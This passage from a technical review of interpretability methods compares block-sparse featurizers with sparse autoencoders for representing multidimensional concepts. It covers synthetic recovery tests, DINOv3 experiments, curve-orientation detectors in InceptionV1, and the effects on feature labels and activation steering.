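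*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links the features of a driving model's SAE when the correlation between their on/off states reaches 0.35. This produced four groups of 27 to 64 features. The groups corresponded to the intended route and to the vehicle's speed, a continuous variable, although neither was used in the clustering. Correlating on/off states can therefore recover continuous structure. Correlating activation strengths failed to do so in Llama, but the models and data are too different for a fair comparison. It is unclear whether each group covers a different range of speeds or the groups only separate fast scenes from slow ones. Plotting tuning curves against speed would show which.

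*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tried to divide a model's activation space into subspaces using clusters of SAE features with similar directions. The graph method produced clusters of such uneven size that none of its 16 configurations gave a valid partition. Spectral clustering, the method used for GPT-2, did give one, and the resulting subspaces scored clearly better than the other baselines. Similar directions therefore seem to contain information about which features belong together, even if they cannot identify every group.

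## Block-sparse featurizers: learning the group during training

A featurizer is any method, such as an SAE, that splits activations into units. A block-sparse featurizer divides its dictionary into blocks of a few directions each before training and switches each block on or off as a whole, so training only has to determine which concept each block represents. Grouping features after training, by contrast, means looking for links that the training loss did nothing to create. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues built three block-sparse featurizers and applied them to vision models.

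Block-sparse featurizers separate whether a concept is present from which value it has, while an SAE's sparsity rule treats the two alike. Few concepts are present at once, so the code should be sparse across concepts, but there is no reason for a present concept's coordinates to be sparse too. For example, a point at 30 degrees on a circle is no more complicated than a point at 90 degrees, although it takes two nonzero coordinates instead of one.

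### From an activation to a few blocks

The basic version computes its output in four steps:

1. A linear encoder computes a short list of numbers for each block, one per direction. The numbers can be positive or negative.
2. The featurizer takes the L2 norm of each list, which is the square root of the sum of the squares.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, with all their numbers, and sets every other block to zero.
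4. The decoder multiplies each number by its direction and adds up the results, so each active block contributes one point in the subspace that its directions span.

Suppose each block has two directions, and the encoder gives three blocks the values (0.87, 0.50), (0.60, −0.10) and (−0.20, 0.30). Their norms are 1.00, 0.61 and 0.36. With k = 1, the featurizer keeps both numbers of the first block. An SAE that kept the two largest of the six numbers would keep 0.87 and 0.60, and lose the 0.50 needed to locate the first concept.

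The L2 norm is the natural measure because any rotated set of perpendicular axes can describe the same point in a subspace, and the choice of axes changes the point's coordinates but not their L2 norm.

Fel and colleagues trace the idea to the group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006 for regressions whose variables come in groups, and to work by Eldar and Bölcskei in 2009 on recovering block-sparse signals. They also derive it from the additive mixture of manifolds. Assume that each concept lies in a subspace with b dimensions and is present with probability π. When present, it is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. If the activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ², the most probable code minimises

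½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² · ln( V · (1 − π)/π )

Here V is the volume of the ball, which grows as R^b. For a large R, a bigger block therefore has to improve the reconstruction more before it is worth activating. The ball is a crude assumption, since a circle occupies only the rim of a disc. Block sparsity describes the flat subspace around a manifold but not the curve inside it.

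### Three versions

Finding the best set of blocks exactly would mean searching through a vast number of combinations, so each version uses a different approximation. Let zᵢ be the numbers in block i and Dᵢ its directions:

| Version | Code | Constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Ex + a, then keep the top k blocks | the overall size of each Dᵢ is at most 1 |
| Grassmannian | zᵢ = γ·Dᵢᵀx, then keep the top k blocks | directions within a block are perpendicular and have length one |
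| Group lasso | Ex + a, then shrink every block | λ·Σ‖zᵢ‖ added to the loss |

All three minimise the squared reconstruction error. In the standard training recipe, an extra term trains the runner-up blocks to reconstruct what the chosen blocks missed.

The vanilla version learns its encoder E and offset a separately from its decoder. The Grassmannian version reuses the decoder as the encoder and learns only one additional number, the scale γ. The group-lasso version has no fixed k. It gives each block a learned threshold θᵢ and computes

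shrink(zᵢ) = max(1 − θᵢ/‖zᵢ‖, 0) · zᵢ

This shortens each block by its threshold and sets to zero any block whose norm is below it. With a threshold of 0.05, the point (0.87, 0.50) becomes (0.82, 0.48), which is still at 30 degrees. An ordinary L1 penalty would subtract 0.05 from each number and turn the point slightly towards the nearer axis.

None of the versions uses a ReLU, which would limit a two-dimensional block with perpendicular directions to a quarter of the circle. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU matters for every version.

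### The circle as one block

A block with two perpendicular directions reconstructs the unit circle exactly. Its numbers are cos θ and sin θ, and its norm is 1 at every angle. With a penalty weight of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation for SAEs, the losses are:

| Code | Active units | Penalty on size | Penalty on number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact SAE code, 4 features | 2 features | 0.127 | 0.200 |
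| 24 tiles, two neighbours active | 2 features | 0.101 | 0.200 |
| 24 tiles, one active | 1 feature | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| One two-dimensional block | 1 block | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With blocks, the two penalties apply to each block's norm and to the number of active blocks. A single block already reaches the value that finer and finer tiles only approach, so tiling offers no further improvement.

A block can also represent a concept that varies in intensity. The norm of the block's activations gives the concept's strength, and their direction gives its value. A threshold on the norm treats every direction alike, whereas a single narrow feature with a fixed threshold responds to a range of angles that changes with the norm.

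Allowing negative activations in an ordinary SAE would let two features reconstruct the circle, but both would be active at almost every angle, and they would still count as two features under the sparsity rule rather than as one group.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on 128 synthetic concepts in a 128-dimensional space, with four present in each sample. Half were straight segments, and the rest were flat disks or curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. The 128 concepts' embedding dimensions add up to nearly 240, so they are in superposition, unlike those in the benchmark of 48 shapes.

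In this experiment, the TopK SAE scored 0.53 and the block-sparse versions scored 0.93 to 0.97. The SAE could use as many of its best-fitting features per concept as the concept has embedding dimensions. Its activations were signed, so two features could have reconstructed a whole circle. Its low score is therefore much better evidence against compact capture than a low score for single features would be.

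Tiling can't easily explain all of the SAE's shortfall. Half the concepts are segments, and one signed feature is enough to represent a segment. If the SAE had recovered every segment perfectly, its average on the other shapes would have been only 0.06, so it probably missed or split many segments too.

An independent test found a smaller advantage. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the Grassmannian version on a similar set of 128 concepts, with 256 blocks of size 3 and four active. They compared it with an SAE of equal size, including versions in which they grouped the SAE's features after training:

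| Method | Concepts independent | Concepts correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation measures the dependence between two features with the others held fixed, much as an Ising coupling does. Grouping features well after training closed most of the gap when the concepts occurred independently. When some concepts tended to occur together, the grouping methods became less accurate, but the block-sparse featurizer did not. Real concepts are often correlated, so the second column is more relevant.

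The two studies report different scores for the blocks themselves, 0.77 and 0.93 or more. Fel and colleagues chose each method's best result from a sweep of settings, which may account for part of the difference. But Jerpelea and Ananthram also varied the number of blocks and how many were active, and neither change brought their featurizer close to one block per concept.

### Splitting and merging

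The main failure in that independent test was that some shapes split across two blocks, so neither block contained the whole shape. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the shape's subspace, whereas two tiles cover different stretches of a curve.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began responding to the same shape early on, and their subspaces grew more alike before separating. They suspect that both blocks first learn the shape's strongest directions. Each block then learns only from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between them. They don't fully understand the process, since the two blocks would reconstruct the shape best if both were active, which would use two of the four available places.

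More active blocks made splitting worse. At k = 8, with four concepts in each sample, no concept remained in a single block. This resembles the dilution of SAEs with a surplus budget, but with blocks in place of features. Blocks therefore remove the reason to tile a circle, but choosing k well still matters.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest and skips any whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already chosen. If two blocks come to overlap strongly, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

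The opposite failure is merging. In the same tests, a block of size 3 sometimes contained up to three unrelated straight concepts. The sparsity rule encourages this because two concepts that share a block need only one active block when both are present, instead of two, and still need only one when either appears alone. The merged block would also have no single correct label.

Merging happens partly because all blocks are the same size, while concepts need different numbers of dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, hoping that training would match them to the right concepts. The usual selection rule chose the larger blocks too often because they tend to have larger norms. Dividing the norms by the expected effect of size favoured the smallest blocks instead. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension, which is close to what the theory suggests,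 also failed.

Training seems to be the problem. They found that a mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than a uniform one if every concept were in the right block. But once a concept has settled in a block, moving it raises the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent leaves it there. Researchers therefore still have to assume a block size before training.

### Description length

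With a real model, nobody has the true shapes to compare against, and reconstruction error alone favours the largest blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore asked how many bits it would take to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. This is the minimum description length principle, under which the best description is the shortest one. The total has four parts:

bits = active blocks + their numbers + remaining error + share of the dictionary

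Blocks help most with the first part. With 8,192 blocks of size 3 and 16 active, specifying which blocks are active takes log₂ C(8192, 16), or about 164 bits. Specifying 48 active features among the same 24,576 directions takes about 497 bits. This comparison somewhat favors blocks, because a good SAE might not need all 48 features.

Larger blocks reduce the reconstruction error but require more numbers, so an intermediate size can be best. To decide how accurate the reconstruction needed to be, the researchers degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and measured the effect on tasks that use them. Classification and segmentation barely got worse as long as at least 80% of the variance remained, while depth estimation needed about 90%.

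They then trained 288 featurizers on 768-dimensional DINOv3 activations. At 80% accuracy, the Grassmannian version gave shorter descriptions than an SAE for every number of blocks and active blocks tested. Blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size decreased slightly as the dictionary widened.

The result for the vanilla version is weaker. Its best block size was 1, 2 or 3, depending on the settings, and a featurizer with blocks of size 1 is an SAE. Fel and colleagues say that grouped codes were shorter for all three versions, but that cannot be true in any setting where size 1 was best. They also caution that the minima are shallow and only the general trend is reliable.

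Each comparison also keeps the number of blocks fixed while their size changes, so an SAE with 8,192 features is compared with a featurizer that has three times as many directions. The description length accounts for the extra numbers and directions, but comparing the best SAE in the whole sweep with the best block-sparse featurizer would be more informative. The researchers give no description lengths for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the image generator whose pictures they changed by moving within blocks.

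### What the blocks in DINOv3 respond to

A continuous variable with a known value allows a more direct test. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around and above them, then looked for blocks that responded to the lighting on every object. One block followed the amount of sunlight, and another followed the cast shadows.

The norm of the first block closely tracked the true brightness. This is good evidence that the featurizer found a physical variable, but the norm is a single number, so one ordinary feature could in principle track brightness too. Evidence for a block over a single feature would have to come from the coordinates inside the block.

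Maps of where blocks are active in an image were also smoother than maps for SAE features, by a factor of about five for blocks of size 4 with 64 active. Tiling would produce this difference, because as the concept's value changes across an image, neighbouring parts activate different SAE features, while the norm of a block can stay the same.

Blocks also detected object classes better than SAE features did. Some of the improvement could come from the choice of direction, because the researchers trained a classifier for each class to find the best direction within a block, whereas an SAE feature has only one direction.

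### How many dimensions a block uses

A block need not use all its dimensions. The *stable rank* of a block's code is its total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 if the points lie along a line and 2 if they are spread evenly around a circle. In a post on their work, Fel and colleagues report that blocks of size 16 in DINOv3 rarely exceed a stable rank of 4, and that the average for 32,000 concepts is between 2 and 4. They conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional.

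The 32,000 concepts probably don't come from a single dictionary of size-16 blocks. The sweep in *Structuring Sparsity* allowed at most 8,192 blocks of that size. Its dictionaries with 32,768 blocks had a maximum block size of 4, so none of their blocks could have a stable rank above 4.

The number also depends on the measure. *Structuring Sparsity* reports the effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions with blocks of size 16, it was roughly ten of the 16 available dimensions (about 60% to 66%). For the group-lasso version, it was less than three. The typical block therefore seems to have a few strong directions and, in two of the three versions, many weaker ones.

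Neither effective rank nor stable rank gives the number of properties that vary. The rippled circle from the earlier calculation, with a second wave half as large as the first, has an effective rank of 3.3 and a stable rank of 2.5, but its intrinsic dimension is 1. So a stable rank of 3 could come from a single continuous property that traces a rippled curve.

A block that merges three unrelated one-dimensional concepts could also have a stable rank near 3. Researchers could test for such merging with the separability and mixture scores that Engels and colleagues used for clusters of SAE features. Without such a test, the stable rank describes the blocks, and it is uncertain how far it also describes the concepts in the model.

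### Coordinates inside a block

The individual numbers in a block have no fixed meaning. If the two axes rotate by 45 degrees, the point (0.87, 0.50) becomes (0.97, −0.26), but rotating the decoder to match gives exactly the same reconstruction and training loss. If researchers labelled each coordinate as they label SAE features, the labels would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Fel and colleagues instead use a block's norm to find where the concept is present, then a principal component analysis of the block's contributions to find how it varies. The analysis orders directions by variance, which gives a repeatable set of axes if their variances differ. On an evenly covered circle the variances are equal, so the axes remain arbitrary. This is harmless if the reader looks at the whole circle, but a label such as "winter to summer" still requires comparing positions with known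 values.

### Regions, experts and landmarks

Other featurizers use different multidimensional units. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied a mixture of factor analysers to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It describes each activation as a point in one of many regions:

x = μᵢ + Wᵢz + noise

The vector μᵢ is the centre of region i, and Wᵢ contains the directions in which activations vary around it. The experiments used ten directions per region and up to 32,000 regions. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad topic such as films. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings and together covered a larger concept such as emotions, so this method also tiles concepts, but with regions instead of directions.

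The method beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks that required finding the part of an activation that controls a given variable. But on the synthetic sums of shapes, Fel and colleagues found that it recovered only 38% of the variance on average.

The low score follows from the assumption that each activation belongs to one region. Suppose one concept contributes (1, 0) and another (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). If each concept has its own region, the first region fits the activation as (1, 0) and the second as (0, 1). The weights of the regions must add up to one, so equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), while adding the two fits would give the correct (1, 1). When Fel and colleagues reused the learned subspaces in this additive way, recovery rose to 0.88, so the subspaces were useful but the mixture combined them wrongly for this data.

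SMixAE (Francel, 2026) uses many small networks called experts, each with a low-dimensional bottleneck. It scored 0.71 on the same test. Fel and colleagues raised the score to 0.85 by replacing its rectifier with signed values and selecting experts by their norms on each input. Because they made both changes, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing the rectifier.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, combined an SAE with a variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder adds random noise to its code. Their model can estimate the dimension of the manifold that a point lies on, which would help with choosing a block size. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best solutions recover data spread over a union of manifolds, where each point lies on one manifold. A language model's activation may instead be the sum of points on several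 manifolds. For text about a hot Tuesday, their model might find the combined dimension of temperature and weekday without separating the two.

Point-based dictionaries such as SpaDE have the same difficulty, because each landmark has to represent a combination of concepts. Averaging the landmarks for a hot Tuesday and a cold Friday changes both concepts, giving a mild temperature and a position inside the weekday ring that belongs to neither day. Changing the temperature while keeping the day requires another landmark for Tuesday. Two blocks of suitable size could represent the concepts separately. A point-based dictionary could avoid the problem by giving each concept its own set of weights, but its landmarks would then have to be grouped by concept, whereas a block-sparse featurizer has groups from the start.

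### Outside vision

Fel and colleagues applied their featurizers to image models and suspect that block sparsity would suit language or video poorly. Concepts in text may be hierarchical or change from one token to the next, and independent blocks represent neither property. Concepts in a language model may also differ widely in embedding dimension, which would make a uniform block size a larger problem than it is for DINOv3.

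Dalili and Mahdavi's *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. It also keeps the blocks with the largest norms, but adds a penalty on the singular values of each block's combined encoder and decoder. All blocks start at the same size, and the penalty favors solutions that leave unneeded dimensions unused. This could reduce the waste from oversized blocks, but it wouldn't necessarily stop unrelated concepts from sharing a block.

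The paper proves that one block can represent a multidimensional concept and that every solution with the lowest possible loss recovers the concept's subspace. Its argument about splitting applies to a rule that activates a single block per input. This is compatible with the splitting that Jerpelea and Ananthram observed, because they used four active blocks and ordinary training, which can end before reaching the lowest loss.

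Robot control provides some evidence beyond images. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compared block-sparse and one-directional featurizers in models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The blocks represented language, the position of the robot's body and progress through a task, as well as what the camera saw. Progress through a task is continuous and changes over time, so blocks can represent at least some concepts with temporal structure. But these models also process images, so this is only indirect evidence of how blocks would represent temperature or dates in a model trained on text.

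## Curve orientation in InceptionV1: neurons, SAE features and one block

Researchers have described how the image classifier InceptionV1 represents curve orientation in terms of its neurons, SAE features and, in 2026, a single block. Because the model and the variable are the same each time, we can compare these units directly. Orientation is also easy to control, since a computer can draw a curve at any angle. A C-shaped arc faces the opposite way after a 180-degree turn and looks the same again only after 360 degrees.

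### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in layer 3b, each of which responds to curves near its own preferred orientation. They rotated photographs that activated one neuron and recorded how all ten responded. Each neuron's tuning curve was roughly Gaussian, and as one neuron's activation faded, another's rose.

They also drew artificial curves with varying orientations and radii. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded across a wide range of radii. The neurons also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations.

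Before the ReLU, a neuron's response was close to zero for curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation and most negative for curves further away. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart, so two or three would be active on any curve. The real neurons were less regular, and their combined tuning curves left two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

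In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the neuron-level description to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its curve neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations.

### The missing detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an L1-penalized SAE on the part of layer 3b where the curve neurons are concentrated, with eight times as many features as that part has neurons. When Gorton repeated the test with artificial curves, some features closely matched the known neurons and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

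An SAE's only input is the neurons' activations, so a feature for a missing orientation has to combine several neurons that respond to it. Gorton also examined a double curve neuron, which split mainly into a feature for left curves, one for right curves and one that still responded to both. In SAEs with a stronger L1 penalty, the maximum activation was lower for the double feature and higher for the other two.

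At the time, this seemed to show that the list of neurons was incomplete and that an SAE could complete it by undoing superposition. Gorton called the work a very early report and supported it with examples rather than a systematic test. But calling detectors "missing" assumes a fixed list of them, which a continuous variable need not have. Michaud and colleagues found near-duplicate directions in another SAE for this model, so more features need not mean more concepts.

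### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues, including Cammarata, returned to the same curves with the Grassmannian version of their featurizer. One block of size 16 was active at every orientation. They compared it with the neurons and with SAE features that each covered a narrow range of orientations. They credit these features to Gorton and label them TopK, but Gorton's SAEs used an L1 penalty.

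To see how the block represents orientation, they turned an artificial curve through a full circle and recorded the block's contribution m at each angle θ. This contribution traces a closed loop, which they split into waves called harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (aₖ·cos kθ + bₖ·sin kθ)

The vectors aₖ and bₖ span a plane for the kth harmonic. When the curve turns once, the point in the kth plane goes round k times, so the first harmonic repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180, the third every 120 and the fourth every 90. The first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's contribution as the curve turns.

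A plain circle would have only the first harmonic. The others are ripples like those in the character-count curve of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Narrow detectors from broad waves

None of these waves is narrow, but a few of them add up to a narrow detector. Take a detector with preferred orientation φ that gives the first three harmonics equal weight:

response = ⅓ · [cos(θ − φ) + cos 2(θ − φ) + cos 3(θ − φ)]

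Each term is a linear readout, because

cos k(θ − φ) = cos kφ · cos kθ + sin kφ · sin kθ

Here cos kθ and sin kθ are the block's coordinates in the kth plane, rescaled to equal size, and cos kφ and sin kφ are fixed weights. The table gives the response at different distances from the preferred orientation, where it is 1:

| Harmonics used | Falls to half at | Falls to zero at | Response at 90° | Response at 180° |
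|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 60° | 90° | 0 | −1.00 |
| First and second | 39° | 60° | −0.50 | 0 |
| First to third | 29° | 45° | −0.33 | −0.33 |

With three harmonics, the response reaches zero at 45 degrees, which is about where Cammarata and colleagues found that the real neurons' response reaches zero. A ReLU then removes the negative values, leaving one main bump and a second, smaller one near 128 degrees that never exceeds 2% of the peak.

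Changing φ moves the bump without changing its shape. Ten values of φ give ten detectors like the neurons, and an eleventh can fill a gap between them. The shared space therefore still represents orientations that have no detector of their own.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose every curve neuron has a Gaussian tuning curve with the same standard deviation s, in radians. The variance of their combined response in the kth harmonic is then proportional to

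exp(−k²s²)

wherever the preferred orientations lie. With s set to 20 degrees, these simple bumps come close to the spectrum that Fel and colleagues measured in the network's raw response to curves:

| Harmonic | Repeats every | Raw response | Block | Gaussian bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43% |
| 2 | 180° | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 120° | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7% |

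The width is chosen to fit, but it is plausible, since a bump of that width falls to 8% of its peak at 45 degrees. In their post, Fel, Kowal and Byun present the harmonics as a property of the representation that nobody had documented before. That may be true, but the harmonics follow almost directly from the bumps that Cammarata and colleagues had already measured.

Fel and colleagues' test against chance doesn't rule this out. They passed an artificial response containing only the first harmonic through the block, and only the first harmonic came out. When they added random noise as strong as the real higher harmonics, the second and third harmonics each held 0.04% of the variance. The measured harmonics therefore don't come from noise or from the block. But ten neurons with ordinary bumps would also pass this test, so it can't show that the network has a harmonic code in addition to its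 curve detectors.

### Curves and their reverses

The second harmonic repeats every 180 degrees, so a readout of it alone gives the same response to a curve and to its reverse. Adding some of the first harmonic makes the two responses unequal. For example, 0.3·cos(θ − φ) + 0.7·cos 2(θ − φ) is 1 at the preferred orientation and 0.4 at the opposite one.

Cammarata and colleagues had seen this pattern in the two layers before 3b, where curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the other way. They called these weak responses echoes. A curve and its reverse can share a tangent line, so a neuron partly sensitive to straight edges should respond to both.

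The neurons in 3b have no echoes. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes connections that could remove them. Earlier detectors for the same orientation excite a curve detector, and those for the opposite orientation inhibit it. Subtracting the opposite response cancels the part that a curve and its reverse share, which the even harmonics represent. The second harmonic remains in later layers, though, because a single narrow bump also contains it.

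Fel and colleagues use the second harmonic to explain a different observation, that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. They attribute this observation to Olah and colleagues, but they seem to have misread them. Olah and colleagues treat the curve detectors as ten copies spaced around a full turn, and their examples of features that repeat every 180 degrees appear to be edge and line detectors. A line, unlike a curve, looks the same after half a turn. The echoes support the second-harmonic explanation better than this observation does.

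Double curve neurons might be another case, if their two preferred orientations are opposite. Gorton attributed them to superposition, with two separate curve features sharing a neuron. The experiment with stronger L1 penalties can't distinguish between the explanations. If only one curve is present, the code with the lowest L1 penalty is a single feature aligned with that curve's activation vector. A stronger penalty would therefore favour separate left and right features whether the neuron mixes two concepts or responds to a harmonic of one.

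Harmonics can also suggest the wrong explanation. A readout of the third harmonic would respond equally to three curves 120 degrees apart. Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4a that could be mistaken for one, because it responds to upward-facing curves and at two other angles. The images that activated it showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Is the block the better unit?

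The neurons and SAE features remain correct local descriptions even when a block summarises the whole family. For example, a neuron that responds to curves within 45 degrees of some orientation still does so. The block adds a coordinate system in which nearby orientations have nearby positions and turning a curve corresponds to a rotation.

| | Neurons | SAE features | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for orientation | 10, plus double curve neurons | many, each with a narrow range | 1 |
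| Coverage | gaps at some orientations | most gaps filled | every orientation |
| Reading an orientation | compare overlapping activations | compare overlapping activations | find the position inside the block |
| Evidence that the network computes with them | traced weights and a hand-built copy | no intervention in Gorton's study | no intervention in InceptionV1 |

An activation vector is a list of neuron activations, so the block's coordinates are weighted sums of the activations of neurons in its own layer. Only neurons in later layers could take those coordinates as input. Fel and colleagues' statement that curve detectors "read from" the manifold is therefore true only in the algebraic sense.

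They also call the multiplicity of SAE features an artefact of the featurizer rather than a property of the network. This is quite convincing for the SAE features. If the first three harmonics have the same proportions as in the raw response, a compact SAE code has an average L1 norm about 2.2 times that of a very fine tiling, compared with 1.27 times on a plain circle. An L1 penalty therefore favours tiling much more strongly here.

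But a sparsity penalty can't explain the ten neurons, because InceptionV1 learned these separate orientation detectors while training to classify images. The neurons are part of the network itself, which applies a ReLU to each of them separately, whereas the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku belonged to a crosscoder. So tiling is part of how InceptionV1 computes with curves, even if the number of SAE features isn't a property of the network.

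Part of the case for the block is that it replaces many units with one, but that unit has 16 numbers, more than the ten original neurons. The first four harmonics hold 96% of the variance in the block's contribution and need only eight dimensions, so a smaller block might do nearly as well. The description-length comparison that favoured blocks used DINOv3, and Fel and colleagues don't report one for InceptionV1.

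The block also misses part of the response to orientation. The first harmonic makes up 59% of the block's variance but only 44% of the raw response's. Since the Grassmannian version can only project the activation and rescale it by a single number, the block must have lost part of the other harmonics. Even if it contains the entire first harmonic, it can contain at most 74% of the raw variance (43.6 / 58.9). The rest could be in a second block, as happened to the shapes that split in Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests.

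The case for the block would be stronger if it made correct predictions about the network. If the connections between two layers of curve detectors depend only on the difference in orientation, the harmonic description replaces a ten-by-ten table of weights with one multiplier per harmonic. This works because a Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, as Olah and colleagues note. The real detectors are unevenly spaced, so the simplification would be approximate, but researchers could check it against the weights.

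An intervention would test the coordinates more directly. Turning a curve by 30 degrees should rotate the first harmonic by 30 degrees, the second by 60 and the third by 90. Researchers could make those rotations inside the block without changing the image, then check whether later neurons respond as if the curve had turned. Rotating only the first harmonic would be a useful control because it creates a combination of coordinates that no single curve produces.

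Fel and colleagues also predict that blocks in deeper layers of the network will represent the combination of how sharply a boundary bends and where it lies on an object, as neurons in area V4 of the visual cortex do. This prediction does not follow from a list of orientation detectors, so finding such blocks would provide evidence for the block as a unit that redescribing the ten known neurons cannot provide.

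## What each form means for labels, steering and reproducibility

Whether a narrow feature or a whole group is the better unit also depends on what a researcher wants to do with it. Researchers mainly use SAE features to label what a model represents and to change its behaviour, and both uses are easier to trust if training a second SAE would produce the same features. Researchers have reported problems with labelling, steering and reproducibility. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that geometry explains many of these problems, because SAEs are designed to find single directions while many concepts lie on curves. One of their experiments is relevant to reproducibility, but the links to labels and to steering with single features are still hypotheses.

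### Labels for tiles and for groups

A tile can have a clear label. For example, a researcher looking for texts about frost may need only the cold-weather feature from Llama, even though its label doesn't show that it belongs to a temperature scale.

A member of a compact group is harder to label correctly than a tile. For example, the feature for the summer half of the winter–summer coordinate has an activation of 1 in July, 0.87 in June and August, 0.50 in May and September, and zero for the rest of the year. Someone who looks only at the texts with the strongest activations will see only July. The label "July" would seem to fit as well as a tile's label does, even though the feature is also active in four other months.

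A detection score can catch some of these errors. A language model receives a feature's label and a mix of texts, and judges which texts activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored the labels of two SAEs with 32,768 features each, using 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature. The average score was 0.72, and half the labels scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

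Suppose the score is the share of correct judgements and the summer feature's five months are equally common among its active texts. The label "July" then fits only 20 of the 100 active texts and scores 0.60, while "May to September" scores close to 1. So a broad feature can score well if whoever labels it also looks at weak activations.

For tiles, a label that is too broad can still score well. If the inactive texts are a random sample, few of them mention the weather, so the label "weather" would score almost as well for the cold-weather feature as "cold weather" does. A test of whether the feature is selective has to include inactive texts about hot days.

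Nobody seems to have compared detection scores for tiles with those for members of compact groups. Paulo and Belrose instead compared features that recur in other SAEs with features that don't. Recurring features scored higher on average, but many features found in only one SAE also had good labels. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. For concepts with known values, researchers could sort detection scores by the width of each feature's tuning curve.

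A label for a whole group of features needs to name the concept and map the positions within it. In Fel and colleagues' examples from the image model DINOv3, one block responds to arches, with the bottom of the arch at one end of its region and the top at the other. Another covers hands holding an object, from the wrist to the fingertips. The label "fingertips" on a single SAE feature could be accurate but omit that the model represents the rest of the hand in the same subspace. A map takes longer to read than a short label, and a few chosen examples can't show how many blocks have a readable map.

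### Chords and arcs

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple of a fixed direction, such as a feature's decoder direction. If the concept lies on a curve, this pushes the activation off the curve.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each with its own tile. Thursday is 154 degrees from Monday. Adding the Thursday tile's direction to a Monday activation has the following effect:

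| Amount added | Angle from Monday | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 77° | 0.45 |
| 2 | 133° | 1.18 |
| 3 | 143° | 2.14 |

Adding Thursday alone moves the activation towards the centre and then out beyond the circle, and it never quite reaches Thursday's angle. Removing Monday while adding Thursday moves the activation to Thursday in a straight line, but halfway there it is only 0.22 from the centre.

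Only 29% of the chord is also closest to one of the days in between, Tuesday or Wednesday, compared with two-thirds of the arc. Throughout that stretch, the chord is at most 0.36 from the centre. The model's answer should therefore jump from Monday to Thursday, perhaps with confused output in the middle.

This problem affects both forms when a researcher changes one feature at a time. In the compact code, the point at 30 degrees has activations of 0.87 for "right" and 0.50 for "up". Raising "up" to 1 moves the point to 49 degrees but also increases its distance from the centre to 1.32. Turning the point while keeping it on the circle requires changing both activations.

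A group of tiles can also steer well if the researcher knows their order. Fading each tile out while the next fades in replaces the long chord with several short ones. The point then stays at least 0.90 from the centre with seven tiles, and at least 0.99 with 24. Steering therefore depends more on whether the researcher has found the group than on which form the SAE has learned.

### Steering along the curve

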